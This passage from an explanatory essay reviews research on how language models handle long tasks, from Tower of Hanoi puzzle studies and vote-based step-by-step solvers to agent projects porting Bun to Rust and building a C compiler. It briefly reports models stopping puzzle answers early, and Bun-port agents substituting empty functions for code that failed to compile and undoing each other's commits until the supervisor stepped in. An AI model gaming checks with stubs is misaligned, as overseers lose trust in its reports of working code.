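With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can list the moves for at most 12 disks. The 128,000 tokens that several models allow in late 2026 are enough for 13. Failure to list the moves for 14 disks in one call is therefore not evidence about a model's reasoning, because no model could fit the list within that limit.

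This doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. In a replication that a user posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may account for some failures, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined two of the puzzles, summarises the original failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences, which cutting a list short would not produce.

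A small, constant error rate per move does not seem to explain the results either. If a model solves the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time, the formula p^n predicts that it solves the 255-move puzzle 66% of the time. The actual rate was close to zero, so errors per move must have been more frequent in the longer puzzle. Consistent with this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve.

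Lawsen's objection to another of the puzzles, River Crossing, is partly right. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted them as failures. Those results should be thrown out. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger versions in training because these are rare on the web.

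Lawsen also asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the solution themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 mostly got it right, using under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The function only has to implement the three-part method described above, calling itself for the two smaller stacks. Its text hardly changes with the number of disks, while the list it prints doubles in length with each added disk.

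The reply shows that a model can write a solver for a task it cannot carry out in one call, as the separate limits on writing and computing would suggest. It doesn't show that the model itself could follow the program for 255 moves. The recursive solution also appears in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce it from memory.

None of the theorems about Transformers predicts a collapse at eight disks. The puzzle doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, because each move can be worked out from its number alone. If i written in binary ends in k zeros, step i moves the (k+1)th-smallest disk. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. A shallow circuit can compute this, and a similar rule gives the direction of the move. The failures are therefore evidence about what these models learned and how they use long texts, not about the limits in the theorems, which would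 hold for any choice of weights.

### A million moves without an error

Five months after the Apple paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a solution for 20 disks, with 1,048,575 moves and no mistakes. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write long chains of thought. Their system, called MAKER, makes a separate set of calls for every move.

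Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of all disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. In the usual strategy for an even number of disks, every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. Even after half a million moves, the model can therefore work out the next one without a record of any earlier moves except the last.

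Shojaee and colleagues had also put the algorithm into the prompt, and the model still failed, so the strategy alone cannot explain the difference. Their test required the model to keep track of the position through one long text, whereas in MAKER ordinary code passes the position to the next call and each text stays short. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, unlike the errors in the single long calls.

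An error rate of one in a thousand would still be hopeless over a million moves, so MAKER takes a vote on each one. It calls the model repeatedly with the same prompt until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose that the right answer comes up with probability p and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. The winner has k more votes than the loser, so the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. The same ratio holds for every such pair, and hence

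chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The following table applies the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues to three error rates.

| Wrong answers | Lead needed for a 95% chance of solving 20 disks | Expected number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 votes | 3.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 4 votes | 4.3 million |
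| 1 in 10 | 8 votes | 10.5 million |

Even a model that is wrong one time in ten could solve the puzzle with about three times as many calls. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls grows as s ln s. If the model makes one error in a thousand calls, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead only one vote larger. The votes on each move can run in parallel, so only about a million rounds must run in sequence. At an assumed two seconds per round, that would take 24 days.

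Voting on longer pieces is less efficient, because two calls must agree on the whole piece. In the cost formula, using pieces of m moves multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m−1). For pieces of 1,000 moves, this factor is about 23,000 if the model errs once in a hundred moves, but only 2.7 if it errs once in a thousand, so a more reliable model has much less need for such small steps. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because its cost per correct answer was far lower than that of the more advanced OpenAI models they considered.

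The calculation assumes that errors are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. But over the full task, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. In many of these cases, the answers were very long or badly formatted. Roughly one in a thousand answers under about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer answers. MAKER therefore discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, rather than trying to repair them. One move still took 18 rounds before an answer was three votes ahead.

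If a wrong answer had been more common than the right one for even a single position, voting would probably have confirmed the mistake, and requiring a larger lead would have made this more likely. The simulations of the universal machine reuse a small set of prompts, whereas MAKER sends more than a million different prompts because the Hanoi solution never returns to an earlier position. The run is good evidence that the model can apply a rule to many new cases, which the checks by Schuurmans and colleagues were not designed to test.

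Solving the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks is not evidence of universality, because a finite-state machine can also do it. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3^20 legal positions, about 3.5 billion, and a machine with a few states for each position is enough. No finite run, however long, can prove that a system is Turing-complete, since a finite-state machine with enough states can reproduce it. A successful run can only support the assumption, on which the proofs of universality depend, that the model keeps following its rules.

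Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program would solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to study reliability over many steps. The approach also requires knowing how to split the task into small steps, and here people supplied both the steps and the strategy. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models split the task, and they report promising results for multiplying large numbers. Writing software would be harder, because two correct versions of a function rarely match word for word, so voting would need another way to determine whether they agree.

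### Inferring a program from examples

In all these experiments, the prompt gave the model its rules or at least the rules of the puzzle. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, August 2026) instead tests whether models can infer an unknown program from its output. It compares them with an ideal predictor based on a small, computable version of the universal prior.

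Ozelim and Zenil use a very simple machine called F. It has a tape of bits and five instructions, which move the head left or right, flip the current bit, and begin or end a loop. Of the about 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 instructions, 86 million are valid programs. Ozelim and Zenil ran every valid program for at most 1,024 steps and gave shorter programs more weight. To predict an output, the reference keeps the programs that agree with the examples so far and adds up their weights. If the remaining programs have a total weight of 0.010, and those that print 11 next account for 0.007 of it, the reference gives 11 a probability of 70%.

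They compared this reference with 105 language model setups, many of which used the same model at a different precision or through a different service. In one task, a model received up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to give the output for a new input. In the other, it received the program's output bit by bit and had to predict whether the next symbol would be 0, 1 or the end of the output.

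The best models answered up to 92% of the questions in the first task correctly. The reference reached 98% after four examples and 100% after five, while the average model reached 62% after eight. Of the models' wrong answers, 41% were exact copies of an output from the examples.

A second measure compares the models' probabilities with the reference. It gives 1 to a predictor that matches the reference exactly, 0 to the worst possible predictor, and 0.5 to one that always considers 0, 1 and the end equally likely. Of the 81 setups for which these probabilities were available, 78 scored below 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right answer 86% of the time but scored 0.33. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the reference.

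The low scores are weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the prompt said that a fixed program had produced the examples but didn't mention F or the preference for short F programs. A model that assigned different probabilities to programs would lose points even if it drew perfect conclusions from the examples. Programs of 13 instructions contain only about 30 bits, and switching to another machine could easily change a program's length by that much. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and say that a test in which the prompt describes F is a necessary next step.

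The reference also predicts poorly when outputs end, because the test set contains no outputs shorter than three bits. In cases where the reference assigned the end a probability of at least 50%, the output ended only 20% of the time. The models assigned it a probability of 24%, which was closer to the actual rate. Predictions about the end account for 89% of the measured difference in the second task. When only the bits are counted, 69 of 80 setups still did worse than a predictor that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. The general finding therefore remains, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of reference.

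One result depends less on that choice. A predictor that follows Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of the true program after seeing another noiseless example, whatever programs it favoured at the start. It may still switch to a wrong answer for a while. The reference did so 46 times, compared with 406 switches to the right answer, and had corrected all of these errors by the eighth example. The models switched from right to wrong 6,545 times and from wrong to right 13,702 times, and 24% of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer. More correct information can therefore make a model's answer worse, which matters for procedures that keep adding text to the window.

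Ozelim and Zenil also ran the same weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at different precisions and through different services, and found that the versions often failed on different tasks. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who had verified all 2,027 of the universal machine's rules would therefore need to verify them again whenever the provider changed how it runs the model. This may not always be possible, because a provider can withdraw a model, as one did with mistral-large-3-675b before Ozelim and Zenil could finish testing it.

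## Tests and observations of the programs models write

Every sequence of 128 bytes has a program that prints it and fits into one answer, because the program can contain the sequence. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find such programs, and shorter ones, by giving each model a list of byte values and asking for the shortest Python program that prints it. The natural sequences were 128 bytes long and came from recorded speech, Wikipedia and human DNA. The synthetic sequences averaged 76 bytes and came from random programs in a small language. These programs could, for example, count upwards in steps of three, reverse a list or interleave two lists, so their output usually has a pattern that a program can exploit.

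The table shows how many of the models' programs printed exactly the right sequence. The last column compares the size of the correct synthetic programs with the size of the output from gzip, a standard compression tool. A value below 1 means the program was smaller.

| Model | Speech, 16-bit | Speech, 8-bit | Wikipedia | DNA | Synthetic | Size relative to gzip (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
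| Llama-3.1-405B | 35.6% | 15.0% | 6.5% | 24.8% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 36.4% | 54.2% | 50.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was right more often on most natural data than on synthetic data, mainly because its programs copied the input. In a sample that Yoran and colleagues checked by hand, more than 95% of the correct programs for natural data simply repeated the input, compared with 20% for synthetic data. GPT-4o still failed on about half of the Wikipedia and DNA sequences, although a copy would have taken only a few hundred tokens. Most errors came from misused operations, such as repeating a character the wrong number of times. In over 30% of the failures checked by hand, the model had split the sequence into pieces and made a mistake in writing or joining them.

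Yoran and colleagues trained a model called SeqCoder on a million pairs of synthetic programs and their outputs. It beat gzip at compressing new synthetic sequences but failed almost completely on natural ones. The training programs may explain part of this gap, because they could contain at most five literal lists of 25 numbers, or 125 arbitrary bytes, so SeqCoder was never trained on a program for 128 bytes without a pattern. But a smaller version also got only 6.5% right on speech sequences of 64 bytes, which are short enough to fit in those lists.

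Longer sequences were harder, but accuracy fell less than it would have if every byte had the same independent chance of error. On 8-bit speech, Llama-3.1-405B got 47.1% of 16-byte sequences right and 14.2% of 128-byte sequences. With independent errors at a constant rate, the second figure would have been 0.2%.

The test cannot measure how far the models were from the shortest program for natural data, because nobody knows how long that program is. The shortest program may not be much shorter than the sequence itself. Gzip reduces 128 bytes of 8-bit speech to 62% of their size and a megabyte to 40%, so some of the patterns that help compression appear only over longer stretches.

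These scores are from 2024 models. In *The Case for Synthesized Data Compression* (2026), frontier models wrote compression programs for five data sets and improved on the best available combinations of compression and decompression speed. Comparing the restored data with the original byte by byte exposed every faulty program. Unlike in the earlier tests, the models worked as agents with tools and could exploit patterns across a whole data set. The results depended on the model, the performance targets and the tools.

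### An instruction list and a file store

Systems that call a language model many times can write a program in parts and check each part before going on. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2023) built an early example, L2MAC, around GPT-4, whose context window then held 8,192 tokens. They modelled it on an ordinary computer, with the language model as the processor. One part of the memory holds a list of instructions and the other holds files. A control unit manages the context.

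The model first turns the user's request into a list of instructions. The control unit puts one instruction into an empty window, and the model works on it by reading and writing files. After each write, the control unit runs a syntax checker and the tests the model has written so far, and returns any errors to the model. When the model signals that it has finished, the control unit checks the files again, prompts it for a summary, and starts a new window with the summary and the next instruction. If the window fills before the instruction is finished, the model saves its code and continues the same instruction from a summary.

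In L2MAC, each file takes up at most half of the free space in the context window, so the model can read a file and write out a complete new version. This lets it correct old work, an ability the theorems on read-write memory also rely on. But the control unit lists all file names in the window. At ten tokens per name, 819 names would fill it, so L2MAC as built cannot use a memory of unlimited size.

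Holt and colleagues had L2MAC and several other systems build three small web applications, with ten runs for each. They used a separate call to GPT-4 to read the code and count how many of the requested features worked.

| Application | GPT-4 alone | AutoGPT | L2MAC | Lines of code, GPT-4 alone | Lines of code, L2MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link shortener | 53.6% | 25.3% | 91.6% | 119 | 330 |
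| Social network | 19.5% | 33.3% | 82.4% | 116 | 395 |
| Chat | 11.0% | 23.1% | 59.4% | 127 | 374 |

AutoGPT, a popular agent at the time, also had a memory and could read and write files. But it condensed the request into six sentences and kept summarising its own history, so it often lost track of files it had written.

At ten tokens per line, even the longest of these programs takes up about 4,000 tokens, less than half of GPT-4's window, so lack of space doesn't explain why GPT-4 working alone stopped at 120 lines. The experiment is evidence that it helps to split up the work and check it, but it didn't test programs too long for one answer. The scoring is also weak, because a model judged the features and the same model wrote both the code and the tests.

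### A prompt held as a variable

L2MAC stores its output outside the window, but the user's request still has to fit inside. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) let a model open a code session that could start further sessions for subtasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts the whole prompt into such a session as a variable, so the request no longer has to fit in the window.

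The top-level model, called the root, receives only the length of the prompt, a short extract, and instructions for using the session. It writes Python code that reads parts of the prompt, searches them, or passes them to further model calls. These calls can run inside a loop, so a few lines of code can send thousands of passages to the model. The results remain in variables, and only a short part of any printed text returns to the root's context window. The process ends when the code stores an answer in a variable named Final. The code can assemble this answer from many pieces, so the answer can be longer than the output limit of any single call.

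Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four tasks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of source code, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers are spread over several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The table gives the scores out of 100 and, where available, the average cost per question. GPT-5 was the root, and its calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

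| System | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5 with summaries of old text | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| GPT-5 in the coding agent OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no further calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
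| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive model, up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents do not fit into its 272,000-token window. An ordinary coding agent did about as well as the recursive model on the first two tasks once the prompt was in a file, so most of the gain there comes from moving the prompt out of the window. On OOLONG, the four-point difference between OpenCode and the recursive model with one level of calls is only two of the 50 questions. The recursive design has a clear advantage only on OOLONG-Pairs, whose prompts would easily fit into the window. That task is hard because the number of pairs to process grows with the square of the number of entries.

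Costs varied widely between runs. With two levels of calls, an OOLONG question cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The median run was cheaper than a plain call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the system had difficulty finding an answer raised the average. The implementation was slow because it made its calls one after another.

The benefit of deeper recursion depends on the model. Going from one level to three raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0. The same change lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion weights, from 23.1 to 21.1 on that task and from 48.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder's code often contained syntax errors, and deeper recursion gave it more opportunities to make them. Without an extra warning in the prompt, it also launched thousands of calls for basic tasks.

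*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two other models and found mixed results. With one level of calls, DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG rose from 0 to 42.1, while Kimi K2's fell from 86.6 to 60.0. DeepSeek's zero is misleading because it found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. On a simple search task that DeepSeek solved perfectly by itself, its score fell to 85 with one level of calls and 70 with two, and the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Wang ran each test only once, with 20 questions, so the scores are rough, but the increase in time is too large to be due to chance.

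In a follow-up, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained the same small model inside different kinds of surrounding code to separate the code's effect from the model's. They trained on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model without such code often did best on the short versions but much worse on the long ones, whereas the recursive system scored similarly on both. For tasks that a Python program can solve by itself, such as following links in a graph, a code session without further calls also did well on the longer versions.

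They then kept the recursive code fixed and changed the model. Extra training on synthetic tasks improved Qwen3.8-27B by an average of 26.9% across eight difficult benchmarks and halved the number of tokens it used. Both the code and the model can therefore substantially affect performance, at least on tasks with known answers.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Software in daily use is far larger than any of these test programs. Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its original version had 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude models to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is well informed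 but not independent.

At ten tokens per line, a program of this size would fill at least 42 answers of 128,000 tokens, and reading it would take more than five context windows the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner ran about 50 workflows (loops of model calls with fixed roles), with up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 working at once.

Before translating any code, Sumner spent three hours working out with the model how to express Zig patterns in Rust. The model wrote the result up in a guide, and a workflow added a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. After a trial with three files, the workflows translated all 1,448. For each file, one call wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and another made corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows because Sumner thinks a model is biased towards code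 it has just written.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days, but none of the code worked at that point. At one stage, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, roughly one for every 33 lines of the original. The compiler gives the location of each error, and the workflows saved its messages in files and used them as a list of tasks.

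Once the program compiled, the workflows turned to Bun's own tests, which are written in TypeScript and so also worked for the Rust version. On Linux there are 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after all tests passed on every platform, and reports that he had not removed or skipped any.

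The models wrote 690 million tokens, about 130 times as many as the original program contains, assuming ten tokens per line. They read about 78 billion tokens, or 113 for every token they wrote. Most of this was repeated text, which is cheaper to process. Sumner puts the total cost at about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year.

The tests did not catch everything, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. The Rust translation looked almost identical and worked in debug builds, but Rust removes this kind of assertion from release builds, and the function call disappeared with it.

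Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release. This is outside evidence for Sumner's claim that Claude Code was already using the Rust port, but it doesn't show how reliable the port is.

### A C compiler without a source program

Unlike Bun's agents, which had a complete program to translate, the agents in another Anthropic project started with only a description of the goal. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in early 2026. They had no internet access, although the model may have learned from the source code of other compilers in training. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had written 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The result could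 compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

No agent directed the others. Each session started with an empty context window, and when it ended, a simple loop started a new one. The agents kept everything that had to outlast a session in a shared repository, including the code, progress notes and descriptions of failed approaches. To claim a task, an agent created a small text file named after the task, and the version control system stopped a second agent from claiming it.

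Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compiled only a random selection. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection. This let the agents work on different bugs in parallel.

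The compiler also had clear weaknesses. Its programs ran less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations switched off, and new features often broke old ones. To start Linux on ordinary PCs, it needed to produce 16-bit code of at most 32 kB. Its code was correct but took up more than 60 kB, so it used GCC for that part. As in the tests of Yoran and colleagues, a correct program was easier to produce than a short one.

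Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison reports that Lattner was generally impressed and thinks that AI is well suited to translating and rewriting programs, while design becomes more important for people.

### Memory, checks and people

All four systems keep text outside the window, but they differ in how they detect mistakes and in how much people contributed.

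| System | Memory outside the window | Checks | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2MAC | Instruction list, files, summaries | Syntax checker, tests written by the model | The request and the control unit |
| Recursive language models | Variables in a Python session | Python's error messages, further calls if the root asks for them | The question, instructions and examples |
| Bun port | Zig and Rust files, porting guide, table of data lifetimes, saved error messages | Rust compiler, existing tests, reviewing calls | The original program, its tests, and one engineer's supervision |
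| C compiler | Shared code, progress notes, task files | Compiler test suites, GCC, real programs to compile | The goal, parts of the design, and the test system |

The memory also supplied information that the models would otherwise have had to produce. In the Bun port, the Zig files specified what the program should do in almost every situation. A port of half a million lines is therefore weaker evidence that models can design software than a new program of that length would be. The C compiler is better evidence, although the models could use GCC to find out what any piece of C code should do.

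Neither project shows how much of the success was due to the model, the surrounding code or the supervision. Sumner combined a new model, a new system of workflows, an unusually thorough test suite and years of experience with the program. He also stepped in when the process went wrong. When agents undid each other's work with version-control commands, he had those commands banned. When they substituted empty functions for ones that didn't compile, he changed the reviewers' instructions. A less experienced supervisor might have noticed these problems later or not at all.

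Carlini had tried the same task with earlier models, so his project allows a rough comparison. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. However, Carlini also improved the tests and the surrounding code during the project, so the new model may not account for the whole difference. Opus 4.6 had been stuck until the kernel test was changed, which shows that the surrounding code mattered too.

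The share that each part contributes may also vary. *Recursive Language Models* found that deeper recursion helped GPT-5 but hurt Qwen3-Coder on the same task, so the value of the code depended on the model. People are more likely to publish projects that succeed, and the two accounts don't show how often similar attempts fail.

Separating the effects of the model, the reviewing calls and the expert supervisor would require repeating a project while changing one of them at a time. Two models, each with and without reviewing calls and with and without an expert supervisor, make eight combinations. Running each combination once would take about $1.3 million at Sumner's cost, or about $160,000 for a project like the C compiler. A single run of each would not show how much the results vary by chance.
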